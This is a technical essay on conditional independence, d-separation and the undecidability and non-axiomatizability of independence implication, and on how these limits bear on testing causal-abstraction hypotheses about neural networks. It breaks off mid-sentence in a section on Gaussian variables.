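# Limits on deciding when one causal structure entails another, and what they mean for interpretability

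## Independence, causal diagrams and what it means for one to follow from another

In a causal diagram, nodes stand for variables and arrows stand for direct influence. If the diagram is correct, certain variables must be statistically independent given the values of certain others. A further question is whether a given set of independences, or of diagrams, forces some additional independence or diagram to hold. Attempts to treat conditional independence abstractly go back to the late 1970s, according to Studený's *Contribution of František Matúš to the Research on Conditional Independence* (2020). A fast procedure finds every independence that follows from a single diagram. For arbitrary lists of independences, mathematicians have proved that no finite list of rules and no computer program can give all the answers. The result about programs holds even for pairs of diagrams.

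Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes. A researcher may suspect that a network runs some simpler algorithm, and can state this precisely using a causal abstraction, a simpler causal model whose behaviour under intervention matches the network's. The researcher might look for supporting evidence in the independences among the network's activations. How much support these can provide depends partly on what independences imply and on whether anyone can determine those implications.

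### Conditional independence

Two variables are independent when learning one leaves the probabilities of the other where they were. Conditional independence is the same idea with some knowledge already in hand. Judea Pearl defines it through belief in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*: A and B are conditionally independent given C if, for someone who knows C, learning B would not change the belief in A. In symbols, P(a | b, c) = P(a | c). Most of the technical literature prefers a version without division, and Li (2024), in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies*, takes it as the definition. The statement X ⟂ Y | Z holds when

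p(x, y, z) · p(z) = p(x, z) · p(y, z) for all values x, y, z.

Here p(x, z) is the probability that X = x and Z = z, and the other terms are defined similarly. The product form still makes sense for values of Z that never occur. It is also a polynomial equation in the probabilities, which will matter when we discuss algorithms. X, Y and Z may each be a set of variables, and when Z is empty the formula reduces to plain independence, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y).

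Let X and Y be independent fair bits, and let Z be their exclusive-or, which is 0 when the bits agree and 1 when they differ. Only four combinations of (x, y, z) occur, (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), each with probability 1/4. Any two of the variables are independent. For example, the pair (X, Z) takes each of its four possible values with probability 1/4, which is 1/2 · 1/2. But if Z is known to be 0, X and Y must be equal, so either one determines the other. The formula fails at x = y = z = 0, where the left side is 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8 and the right side is 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16. So X ⟂ Y holds, but X ⟂ Y | Z does not.

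Conditioning can also remove a dependence. Let Z be a fair bit and let X and Y both be copies of it. X and Y are dependent because they always match, but given Z, both are constants, and a constant is independent of everything. So neither X ⟂ Y nor X ⟂ Y | Z implies the other, and one has to track each conditioning set separately.

A variable may appear on both sides of an independence statement. For example, Y ⟂ Y | X holds exactly when X determines Y. To see why, take two different values y and y′ of Y. Y cannot have both at once, so the left side of the formula is zero. The right side must then also be zero, so at least one of p(y, x) and p(y′, x) is zero. Therefore, for each x that occurs, Y has only one possible value. This is functional dependence, Y = f(X) for some function f, and it is how a unit in a neural network relates to its inputs when the network adds no randomness.

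### Causal diagrams and d-separation

A causal diagram is a directed graph without cycles, often called a DAG or a Bayesian network structure. In *Theory-independent limits on correlations from generalised Bayesian networks*, a paper on quantum correlations that begins with a short account of the classical theory, Henson, Lal and Pusey (2014) read an arrow X → Y as meaning that X may directly influence Y. Because an arrow only allows for influence and excludes nothing, all of a diagram's content lies in its missing arrows.

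The link to probability is a factorization. Any joint distribution splits into a product P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, where each variable depends on all the earlier ones. A diagram shortens the factors. If the parents of a variable are the nodes with arrows into it, a distribution satisfies the diagram when

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) · … · P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

Equivalently, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, where its descendants are the nodes reachable from it by following arrows forward. Every distribution satisfies a diagram with an arrow between every two variables.

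The independences in the definition usually imply others, which soon become tedious to derive by algebra, but one can read them off the diagram instead. In a chain X → Z → Y or a fork X ← Z → Y, X and Y are in general dependent, and knowing Z makes them independent. In a collider X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent, but knowing Z may make them dependent. Knowing a descendant of Z can also make them dependent, since it is evidence about Z. Henson and colleagues give the example of a collider where Z equals 1 when x = y and 0 otherwise, which is the exclusive-or with its two values swapped.

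The graphical test that combines these observations is d-separation. In the wording of Hitchcock (2010), in *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation*, a set Z d-separates X and Y when every path between them, whichever way its arrows point, contains at least one variable that

- is a collider on that path, with neither itself nor any of its descendants in Z, or
- is not a collider on that path, and is in Z.

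A variable of either kind closes the path. A small diagram shows the test at work; its pattern comes from the example in Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*. Let S have arrows to A and to B, let A and B both have arrows to C, and let C have an arrow to D. One may think of S as the season, A as a sprinkler, B as rain, C as wet pavement and D as slippery pavement. The factorization is

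P(s, a, b, c, d) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(b | s) · P(c | a, b) · P(d | c).

Two paths join A and B, the fork A ← S → B and the collider A → C ← B. If we condition on nothing, the fork is open, so the sprinkler and the rain are in general dependent. Conditioning on S closes the fork, and the collider stays closed because neither C nor D is in the conditioning set, so A ⟂ B | S. We can also derive this from the factorization. Summing over d reduces the last factor to 1, summing over c does the same to the next, and P(s) · P(a | s) · P(b | s) remains. If we also condition on D, we can no longer sum over d, the collider opens, and A and B may be dependent again. For example, if the pavement is slippery and we know the season, learning that it did not rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. D and S are independent given C, because every path from S to D passes through C and leaves it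 by the arrow into D.

Geiger and colleagues state the theorem that makes this test reliable. If the test finds a separation, the corresponding independence holds in every distribution that satisfies the diagram. If it finds none, at least one distribution satisfies the diagram but violates the independence, so no other test that uses only the arrows could find more independences. The test is also fast, with a running time proportional to the number of arrows. Their algorithm first marks every node that is in the conditioning set or has a descendant there, then searches outward from the starting node, skipping any step that would pass through a closed variable. Paths that loop back on themselves don't need a separate check, because an open path with a loop always contains an open path without one.

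### Entailment

The theorem concerns every distribution that satisfies the diagram, and entailment in general is defined the same way. Premises entail a conclusion when every distribution that satisfies the premises also satisfies the conclusion. The premises may be conditional independence statements, one diagram, or several diagrams. Li defines two diagrams as jointly implying an independence when it holds in every distribution that satisfies both. A diagram follows from other diagrams when every independence it implies follows from them.

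Showing that an independence holds in one distribution is much weaker than showing that a diagram entails it. The exclusive-or distribution satisfies the collider X → Z ← Y, and X ⟂ Z happens to hold in it, but the diagram does not entail X ⟂ Z. If Z is instead 1 only when both bits are 1, the diagram stays the same but Z depends on X. Researchers who infer diagrams from data often assume faithfulness, meaning that a distribution has no independences beyond those its diagram implies. The exclusive-or distribution is a standard violation. It also satisfies X → Y ← Z and Y → X ← Z, so even the complete table of probabilities is not enough to determine which of the three bits was computed from the other two.

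*Decision Problems in Information Theory* (Abo Khamis, Kolaitis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an entailment that holds: X ⟂ Y and X ⟂ Z | Y together entail X ⟂ Z. The second premise gives p(x | y, z) = p(x | y), and the first makes this equal to p(x). So X is independent of Y and Z jointly, and therefore of Z alone. The argument holds however many values the variables have and whatever their probabilities. The entailment fails if the second premise and the conclusion are swapped. X ⟂ Y and X ⟂ Z do not entail X ⟂ Z | Y, because the three bits in the exclusive-or example are pairwise independent, but any two are dependent given the third.

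One counterexample refutes an entailment, but no number of agreeing examples can establish it. For instance, three independent coin flips satisfy every statement in the last paragraph, but this doesn't show which statements follow from which. The implication problem is to decide whether any given list of conditional independence statements entails another. In the usual version, and in Li's, each variable takes finitely many values, but the number isn't fixed in advance.

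### Entropy and conditional mutual information

Many proofs about entailment replace probabilities with entropies, which turn products into sums. The entropy of a variable is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x),

summed over its values. It is the average amount of information, in bits, that one gains by observing X, as James, Ellison and Crutchfield (2011), in *Anatomy of a Bit*, explain. A fair bit has entropy 1 and a constant has entropy 0. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) = H(X, Y) − H(Y) is what remains uncertain about X for someone who knows Y, and it is zero exactly when Y determines X. From joint entropies one builds the conditional mutual information,

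I(X; Y | Z) = H(X, Z) + H(Y, Z) − H(X, Y, Z) − H(Z),

which measures how much X and Y reveal about each other to someone who knows Z. Without Z it becomes the mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

The quantity I(X; Y | Z) is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when X ⟂ Y | Z. This is because it equals the average of the logarithm of p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) · p(y | z)), a standard measure of the gap between the actual distribution and the one that independence would produce, which is zero only when the two are the same. In the exclusive-or example, each bit has entropy 1, each pair has entropy 2, and all three together still have entropy 2 because any two bits determine the third. So X alone gives no information about Y, with I(X; Y) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, but I(X; Y | Z) = 2 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 1 because X determines Y once Z is known.

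The entailment from Abo Khamis and colleagues now has a proof that hardly mentions probability. The information that X shares with Y and Z jointly splits in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The premises make the left side zero. Neither term on the right can be negative, so both are zero. The first being zero is the conclusion, and the second being zero also gives X ⟂ Y | Z. Some valid entailments can't be proved this way, and the difficulties with inference rules for independence begin with them.

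### What an algorithm can settle

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm stops with the correct answer to every question in the class, and undecidable otherwise. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) surveys examples from across mathematics and traces them all to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in every case. If one could, we could use it to write a program H that stops on input x exactly when program number x, run on its own number, does not stop. Then H, run on its own number, would stop exactly when it does not stop, which is a contradiction. To prove that another class is undecidable, mathematicians usually show how to translate each halting question into a question of that class, so that an algorithm for the new class would solve the halting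 problem.

Undecidability applies only to infinite classes of questions, as Poonen stresses. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Any finite set of questions is decidable for the same reason, because a program could print the answers from a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. For more than three centuries no one could say whether such a program would ever stop, until Andrew Wiles proved that it would not. Similarly, whether one particular list of independences entails one particular conclusion may be hard to determine, but it is not undecidable in this sense. Mathematicians also call a single statement undecidable when a given system of axioms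 neither proves nor refutes it. Poonen connects the two senses by showing that, under mild conditions, an undecidable class contains infinitely many questions that a given axiom system cannot settle, though each still has an answer.

For some undecidable classes, including the implication problem, a search can confirm one of the two answers. Abo Khamis and colleagues describe a procedure that looks for a counterexample among distributions whose variables have one possible value each, then two, then three, and so on. At each size, the premises and the failure of the conclusion are polynomial equations and inequalities in finitely many unknown probabilities, and a theorem of Alfred Tarski gives an algorithm for deciding whether such a system has a solution in the real numbers. If the entailment fails, the search eventually finds a counterexample. If the entailment holds, the search runs forever,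 and an observer can never tell whether it will stop later. No second search can confirm every entailment that holds, because running both searches until one finished would decide the implication problem, which is undecidable.

Decidable problems can still be impractical to solve, and complexity theory classifies them by how the time or memory they need grows with the input. A problem is hard for a complexity class when every problem in the class can be translated into it quickly, meaning in time bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. An efficient method for the hard problem would then give an efficient method for the whole class. *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (Makowski, 2024) proves a hardness result for the implication problem with a cap on the number of values per variable. The proof starts from a puzzle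 that asks whether a k-by-k grid can be filled, given a set of tiles, rules about which may be neighbours, and a starting tile for one corner. The input lists k in binary, so twenty digits are enough to specify a grid a million squares wide. This puzzle is among the hardest problems in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a program can check in exponential time. Makowski translates each puzzle into a capped implication question in which the entailment fails exactly when a tiling exists. Because a "yes" to one is a "no" to the other, the capped implication problem is hard for co-NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "no" answers have evidence of this kind. As with undecidability, the result describes the problem as a whole, and many individual entailments, such as the one with the two-line proof above, are easy.

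## What a causal abstraction claims, and three ways to check it

Independence statements become relevant to interpretability when a hypothesis about a network is exact enough to imply some. Suppose a neural network receives three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. A person might add the first two digits and then add the third. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with the hypothesis that the network does the same. (Its first author, Atticus Geiger, is not the Geiger of the d-separation theorem.) If so, some group of units carries S = a + b, and the network computes its output O as S + c. Correct answers alone are poor evidence for this hypothesis, because a network that added b and c first, or all three digits at once, would give the same answers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*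 (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) points out that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps.

### Two models and a translation

Comparing a network with an algorithm starts with writing both as causal models. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. The low-level model N is the network. Its variables are the units, and its mechanisms come from the weights and activation functions. The high-level model A is the hypothesised algorithm, with variables a, b, c, S and O and mechanisms S = a + b and O = S + c. Both models are deterministic, so probabilities enter only when someone chooses a distribution over the inputs.

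An intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants and leaves the rest unchanged. If we run A on the input (1, 2, 3) and set S to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12, even though a + b is still 3.

Two translations connect the models. One, written τ, turns a complete state of the network, meaning the values of all its units, into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. A is a causal abstraction of N under these translations when

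τ(run(N, i)) = run(A, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where run(N, i) is the state that N reaches under i. On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm. Choosing an input counts as an intervention, so the equation also requires the two models to agree on ordinary runs.

A translation usually discards detail, and the equation limits what it may discard. Two low-level values can't share a high-level value if they have different effects downstream. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call this the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. In their example, a nutritionist adds two kinds of cholesterol into a single total. One kind raises the rate of heart disease and the other lowers it, so "setting total cholesterol to 200" has no definite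 effect. In the adding network, the digits 4 and 5 give S = 9, and so do 3 and 6. The group of units may respond to the two pairs with different activations, but if both patterns translate to S = 9, they must lead to the same output for every c.

### One group of units for each variable

Nothing so far ties S to any particular part of the network. Constructive abstraction adds this requirement. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, consider it the cleanest of several notions of abstraction, though they expect weaker ones to suit some applications better. It requires that τ and ω come from an alignment with two parts:

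- a partition of the network's units into separate groups, one non-empty group for each high-level variable, plus a possibly empty group of leftover units that correspond to nothing;
- for each high-level variable, a map from the activations of its group to the variable's values.

The alignment determines τ, which applies each map to its own group and ignores the leftover units. It also determines ω, under which an intervention on the network counts as setting S to 9 if the network states compatible with it translate into exactly the algorithm states in which S is 9. In practice, such an intervention forces the whole S group into a pattern that translates to 9. Forcing only half of the group usually has no counterpart in the algorithm.

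Once the groups are chosen, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues construct the map for S by running both models on every input. The S group's pattern on (4, 5, 1) translates to 9, because S is 9 when the algorithm runs on that input. If the group shows the same pattern on (2, 2, 1), where S is 4, there is no consistent map and the abstraction fails. An alignment built this way doesn't cover patterns that no input produces.

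A network with three hidden units is enough to illustrate this:

u = a + b, v = a + b + c, w = c.

If the output is u + w, the hypothesis is true with {u} as the group for S. Setting u to any value s makes the output s + c, which is also the algorithm's output when S is set to s. The units v and w are left over.

Trained networks tend to spread a quantity over many units that also carry other things. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore allow a change of coordinates before the grouping. For instance, one can rotate the space of a layer's activations and form groups from the new axes. They describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers found no constructive abstraction using groups of the original units, but they found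 one after a rotation. From here on, the alignment map includes any such change of coordinates, and whether an abstraction exists depends on which changes are allowed.

The equation either holds or fails, but researchers often report the fraction of cases in which it holds. Pîslar and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers perfectly, and found that the hypothesis that the model computes a partial sum of the first two was only partly accurate in the middle layers.

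### The independence and what it leaves out

The algorithm's causal diagram has arrows from a and b to S, and from S and c to O. By d-separation,

O ⟂ (a, b) | S, c.

This independence also follows without the diagram. If the hypothesis is true, O equals S + c on every ordinary run, so once S and c are known, a and b give no further information about O. This holds for every distribution over the inputs, so a violation would refute the hypothesis. For example, suppose the group that supposedly carries S carries only a. Among runs where the group's value is 1 and c is 3, the output is 4 + b, which still depends on b.

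The hypothesis also predicts the effects of interventions. For each of the 1,000 inputs and each of the 19 possible values s of S, forcing the group into a pattern that translates to s must make the output s + c, whatever a and b are. Geiger, Lu and colleagues do this with interchange interventions, which replace the group's activations with those it has on another input. If the network is processing (1, 2, 3) and its S group receives the activations it would have on (4, 5, 6), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

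The independence can hold when these claims are false. In an appendix, Geiger, Lu and colleagues describe a network with the hidden units u, v and w defined above, whose output is v. We can read a + b from u without error, but the network never uses u because its output weight is zero. They used the example to criticize probing, which trains a classifier to read a quantity from a network's activations. It is also a counterexample here when we compare it with the network whose output is u + w.

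| Network | Output | u, v, w on (1, 2, 3) | Output on (1, 2, 3) | Output on (1, 2, 3) with u set to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | u + w | 3, 6, 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Direct | v | 3, 6, 3 | 6 | 6 |

The two networks have the same unit values and the same output on every input. They therefore have the same joint distribution for any distribution of inputs, and so the same independences, correlations and mutual information. Yet with {u} as the group for S, the hypothesis is true of the two-step network and false of the direct one.

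O ⟂ (a, b) | S, c can hold without S being inside the network. Any network that adds correctly has O = (a + b) + c, so the independence holds even if someone computes S = a + b by hand. It confirms that the answers are right and that the proposed reading of S is accurate, but it doesn't show how the network gets from S to O.

Xia and Bareinboim cite a general theorem behind such examples: without further assumptions, observations generally don't determine the effects of interventions. Knowing the wiring could help here. If a and b affected the output only through u, then O would be a function of u and c. All 190 combinations of u and c occur among the inputs, so ordinary runs would determine this function completely, and the hypothesis would follow. But in both networks above, a and b can also affect the output layer through v, so we have to look at the output weights or intervene to learn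 which route matters.

### Direct test, derivation and search

We can test directly whether a hypothesis of this kind is true of a given network under a given alignment. We can also try to derive the hypothesis from a list of independences, which would show that it is true in every system that has them. The undecidability theorems concern this kind of derivation. If we have a network and an algorithm but no alignment, we can search for an alignment that makes the hypothesis true.

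A direct test involves running the network. As Geiger, Lu and colleagues observe, a neural network is a closed and controlled system, so the usual problem of unobserved variables in causal inference doesn't arise. With finitely many inputs, the test is also finite. The adding network has 1,000 inputs, so there are a million ways to choose one input to process and another to supply the activations of the S group. Running all of them settles whether u plays the role of S. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so researchers test a sample. The remaining uncertainty is statistical and unrelated to undecidability.

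The test needs a rule, fixed beforehand, for which manipulations count as setting S. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how a causal claim becomes untestable without one. In their example, the data on two quantities X and Y fit both X → Y and Y → X. Someone who believes X → Y predicts that setting Y to 5 will leave the distribution of X unchanged. If the distribution does change, they can reply that the experimenter must have intervened on X as well. The same reply could explain away any unfavourable result. Choosing an alignment before the experiment rules out this reply, because the alignment specifies which activations count as S = 9.

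In the search version of the problem, no alignment is given, and the task is to decide whether any alignment works. If S must correspond to a group of hidden units, the direct network above has only seven candidates, and all of them fail. Groups without v have no effect on the output, and replacing v replaces the whole sum, including c. A layer of 768 units, the width of GPT-2 small, has about 10²³¹ candidate groups, which is finite but far too many to enumerate. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) studies the related question of whether some model similar to a proposed high-level one is an abstraction of the low-level one. It shows that a nondeterministic procedure can answer this in time polynomial in the number of interventions times the number of background settings. So at least some finite versions of the search are decidable, though deciding them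 may be slow.

The result of a search also depends heavily on which alignment maps are allowed. Suppose we replace the direct network's coordinates u, v and w with u, v − u and w. On ordinary runs v − u equals c, and the output v is the sum of the first two new coordinates. If we set u to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3) and hold v − u at 3, both v and the output become 12. The hypothesis is true of the direct network in these coordinates, with u as S, although u still has an output weight of zero. The intervention works because it changes v along with u. It is debatable whether this shows that the network "really" adds in two steps. A short calculation shows that no rotation of the axes has this effect.

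Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result of this type in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If any invertible change of coordinates within a layer is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, as long as interventions use only activations that inputs can produce. They also assume that there are countably many inputs, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Under these assumptions, an unrestricted search would always succeed, so its success would not be evidence for one algorithm over another.

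Derivation uses only a list of independences, without running a particular network. The two-step and direct networks show that independences alone can't establish the interventional part of the hypothesis, but they may still establish its observational part, such as O ⟂ (a, b) | S, c. Deciding whether a given list does so is an instance of the implication problem. If the list doesn't, the counterexample may be very different from the network a researcher is studying, which could still pass a direct test.

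*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes work on causal abstraction as finding and checking alignment maps between two given models, which covers search and direct tests. The literature doesn't appear to discuss derivation from independences, so we have to infer from the definitions when an interpreter would need it.

We can use entailment to combine findings from several studies. Suppose one study finds that c is independent of the activations of a group G, and another finds that c is independent of a later group G′ once G is known. The entailment with the two-line proof in the previous section then implies that c is independent of G′, so nobody needs to measure this. But both findings must come from the same distribution of inputs. For example, S is independent of c if the three digits are independent and uniform, but in a dataset that contains only problems with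 a total of 10, S equals 10 − c, so c determines S.

Another is reasoning about models the researcher can't test directly. An outside researcher may have access to a model's published statistics but not its weights, or may want to know what will remain true after further training. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that people almost never want to explain just one artifact at one specific time, and that they want to predict its behaviour on unseen inputs and after more learning. If some independences can be expected to survive the change, we can derive what else must survive with them, whereas a direct test would require the new model.

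Proving general theorems about representations also requires derivation. Such a theorem might state that in every network whose activations satisfy certain independences, c is independent of some further group of units. Testing individual networks cannot prove this, no matter how many are tested. A calculation with entropies may be enough for a short list of premises, but a method that worked for every list would solve the implication problem.

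## Why no finite list of rules is complete

One method for handling any list of independences would be to write down a few rules that derive new independences from known ones, and have a computer apply them until nothing new appeared. For a few years in the 1980s, four rules seemed to be enough. They apply to statements X ⟂ Y | Z in which the three sets share no variables, which excludes functional dependences such as Y ⟂ Y | X.

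### The semi-graphoid rules

Studený (2013), in *Semigraphoids are Two-Antecedental Approximations of Stochastic Conditional Independence Models*, a paper that first appeared in 1994, gives the four rules, which in our notation are:

- Symmetry: X ⟂ Y | Z gives Y ⟂ X | Z.
- Decomposition: X ⟂ (Y, W) | Z gives X ⟂ Y | Z.
- Weak union: X ⟂ (Y, W) | Z gives X ⟂ W | (Y, Z).
- Contraction: X ⟂ Y | Z and X ⟂ W | (Y, Z) together give X ⟂ (Y, W) | Z.

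Symmetry is obvious from the definition. The other three all come from one identity about conditional mutual information:

I(X; Y, W | Z) = I(X; Y | Z) + I(X; W | Y, Z).

No term here can be negative, so if the left side is zero, both terms on the right are zero, which gives decomposition and weak union. If both terms on the right are zero, the left side is zero, which gives contraction.

With these rules we can redo the entailment that took two lines of probability earlier, without mentioning probability at all:

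1. X ⟂ Y (premise)
2. X ⟂ Z | Y (premise)
3. X ⟂ (Y, Z), from 1 and 2 by contraction
4. X ⟂ Z, from 3 by decomposition
5. X ⟂ Y | Z, from 3 by weak union

Geiger and Pearl (1993), in *Logical and Algorithmic Properties of Conditional Independence and Graphical Models*, define a derivation as a sequence of statements, each of which is a premise or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A set of rules is complete when every statement that the premises entail has a derivation.

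Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, trace the rules to the statistician A. P. Dawid. They explain weak union and contraction as the idea that learning an irrelevant fact doesn't change which other facts are relevant. Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz introduced the name semi-graphoid for any collection of statements closed under the four rules. According to *Conditional independence on semiring relations* (2023), the rules also hold for notions of independence in databases, possibility theory and the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. Pearl and Paz conjectured that the rules were complete, but in 1989 Milan Studený found a valid rule that doesn't follow from the four, and in 1992 he proved that no finite list of rules is complete.

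### A rule that runs in a circle

Studený's extra rule has three premises:

X₀ ⟂ X₁ | X₂, X₀ ⟂ X₂ | X₃ and X₀ ⟂ X₃ | X₁.

It allows us to swap the last two variables in each of them, which gives

X₀ ⟂ X₂ | X₁, X₀ ⟂ X₃ | X₂ and X₀ ⟂ X₁ | X₃.

To prove this, write H₀₁ for the joint entropy of X₀ and X₁, and similarly for the other combinations. The premises say that these three quantities are zero:

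I(X₀; X₁ | X₂) = H₀₂ + H₁₂ − H₀₁₂ − H₂

I(X₀; X₂ | X₃) = H₀₃ + H₂₃ − H₀₂₃ − H₃

I(X₀; X₃ | X₁) = H₀₁ + H₁₃ − H₀₁₃ − H₁

Their sum is

(H₀₁ + H₀₂ + H₀₃) + (H₁₂ + H₂₃ + H₁₃) − (H₀₁₂ + H₀₂₃ + H₀₁₃) − (H₁ + H₂ + H₃).

The quantities for the swapped statements are different, such as I(X₀; X₂ | X₁) = H₀₁ + H₁₂ − H₀₁₂ − H₁, but the three add up to the same twelve terms in a different order, so their sum is also zero. None of the three can be negative, so each is zero and the swapped statements hold. The same argument works in the other direction.

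Nooitgedagt's bachelor's thesis *Conditional Independence* (2008), written to give a readable proof of Studený's theorem, proves the rule for cycles of any length. For j from 1 to n, with j + 1 meaning 1 when j = n, the rule is that X₀ ⟂ Xⱼ | Xⱼ₊₁ holds for every j exactly when X₀ ⟂ Xⱼ₊₁ | Xⱼ holds for every j.

A more intuitive argument gives the same result. If X₀ ⟂ Xⱼ | Xⱼ₊₁, then Xⱼ contains no information about X₀ beyond what Xⱼ₊₁ contains, so the amount of information about X₀ can't decrease from one variable to the next. Because the variables form a circle, it can't increase either. Every variable in the circle therefore contains the same amount of information about X₀, and once Xⱼ is known, Xⱼ₊₁ adds none.

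This already matters when someone combines interpretability findings from several studies. Suppose the findings show that an input c is independent of the activations of group G₁ given those of G₂, of G₂ given G₃, and of G₃ given G₁. Then c is also independent of G₂ given G₁. Combining the findings two at a time would miss this, because no two of them entail anything new on their own.

The semi-graphoid rules can fail to generate a valid rule only if it has at least three premises. After the original conjecture failed, Pearl and Paz proposed a weaker one, that the four rules generate every valid rule with at most two premises, and Studený proved it. For any two statements, some distribution satisfies exactly the statements that the four rules derive from them, so the two statements entail nothing else. The full proof takes 26 pages, in which he builds ten kinds of distribution and uses them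 to rule out about sixty situations.

### Removing one link

The circular rule has a separate version for each cycle length, so adding it to the list would mean adding infinitely many rules. But a finite list can sometimes cover infinitely many cases. For example, if X₁ determines X₂, X₂ determines X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, then X₁ determines Xₙ. This conclusion needs all of these premises, yet one rule with two premises handles chains of every length, because each application produces a new statement that the next application can use. To show that cycles can't be handled the same way, we have to show that an incomplete cycle produces no new statement of any kind.

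Nooitgedagt starts with a distribution in which the information about X₀ climbs at every step. X₀ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n, and Xⱼ is the smaller of j and X₀. For n = 3 there are three equally likely outcomes:

| X₀ | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X₁ is constant, so it gives no information about X₀. X₂ gives about 0.92 bits, and X₃ equals X₀, so it gives all 1.58 bits. Each of X₁ and X₂ is a function of the next variable, so X₀ ⟂ X₁ | X₂ and X₀ ⟂ X₂ | X₃ hold. The statement that would link X₃ back to X₁, X₀ ⟂ X₃ | X₁, fails because X₃ still determines X₀ when X₁ is given. The swapped statements X₀ ⟂ X₂ | X₁ and X₀ ⟂ X₃ | X₂ also fail.

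This distribution still has unwanted independences. For example, X₁ is constant, so it is independent of everything. We can remove these independences by combining the distribution with others. To combine two distributions, we sample them independently and let each new variable be the pair of old variables with the same index. Their conditional mutual informations then add, so an independence holds in the combination exactly when it holds in both distributions. Each distribution we combine therefore only has to break some of the unwanted independences while preserving the n − 1 remaining links.

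Two more kinds of ingredient are enough. In the first, X₁, …, Xₙ are all copies of one bit, and X₀ is another bit that is correlated with it but doesn't determine it. Then X₀ ⟂ Xᵢ | Xⱼ holds for all distinct i and j from 1 to n, because Xᵢ and Xⱼ are equal. But no unconditional independence holds, and neither does Xᵢ ⟂ Xⱼ | X₀.

The second kind of distribution generalizes the exclusive-or. We choose a group of variables, make them random bits whose sum is always even, and make all other variables constant. A statement fails in this distribution exactly when it mentions the whole group and has members of the group on both sides of the ⟂ sign. We include one such distribution for every group of four variables, so every statement about four or more variables fails in at least one of them. We also include one for every group of three, except the groups {X₀, Xⱼ, Xⱼ₊₁} that belong to the links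 we are keeping.

An independence statement holds in the combination of all these distributions only if it is about one of the excepted groups and has a variable after the bar. Up to symmetry, there are three such statements for each group. Xⱼ ⟂ Xⱼ₊₁ | X₀ fails for the copied bits, and X₀ ⟂ Xⱼ₊₁ | Xⱼ fails for the climbing distribution. Only X₀ ⟂ Xⱼ | Xⱼ₊₁ is left, which is the link itself. So for every incomplete cycle with n − 1 links, there is a distribution whose only independences are those links and their mirror images, apart from trivial statements in which one side is empty.

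### The theorem

Suppose that some finite list of valid rules is complete. Let m be the largest number of premises in any of its rules, and consider a cycle with n links, where n is larger than m and at least 3. We start with the n links and their mirror images, and try to apply a rule.

The rule uses at most m statements, so it leaves at least one link unused. The statements it uses all hold in the distribution for the cycle without that link, and because the rule is valid, its conclusion holds there too. But the only independences in that distribution are the other links and their mirror images, which are already on our list. So neither this rule nor any other adds anything new, no matter how often we apply them. Yet the full cycle entails X₀ ⟂ X₂ | X₁, which isn't on the list. The rules are therefore not complete, which is Studený's theorem.

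The argument depends only on the limit on how many premises a rule can have, not on the number of rules. An infinite list in which every rule has at most a hundred premises would still fail on a cycle of 101 links. If we drop the limit, the list of all valid entailments is complete, but it doesn't help in practice because we would first have to know which entailments are valid.

### Gaussian variables

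More entailments hold when we consider only some kinds of distribution, so a finite list might be complete for those kinds. For example, if the variables are Gaussian, X ⟂ Y and X ⟂ W imply X ⟂ (Y, W). The exclusive-or example shows that this is false in general. Studený's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a finite list can be complete for Gaussian variables.

Sullivant (2007), in *Gaussian Conditional Independence Relations Have No Finite Complete Characterization*, settles it with a different cycle. For n ≥ 4, take the statements

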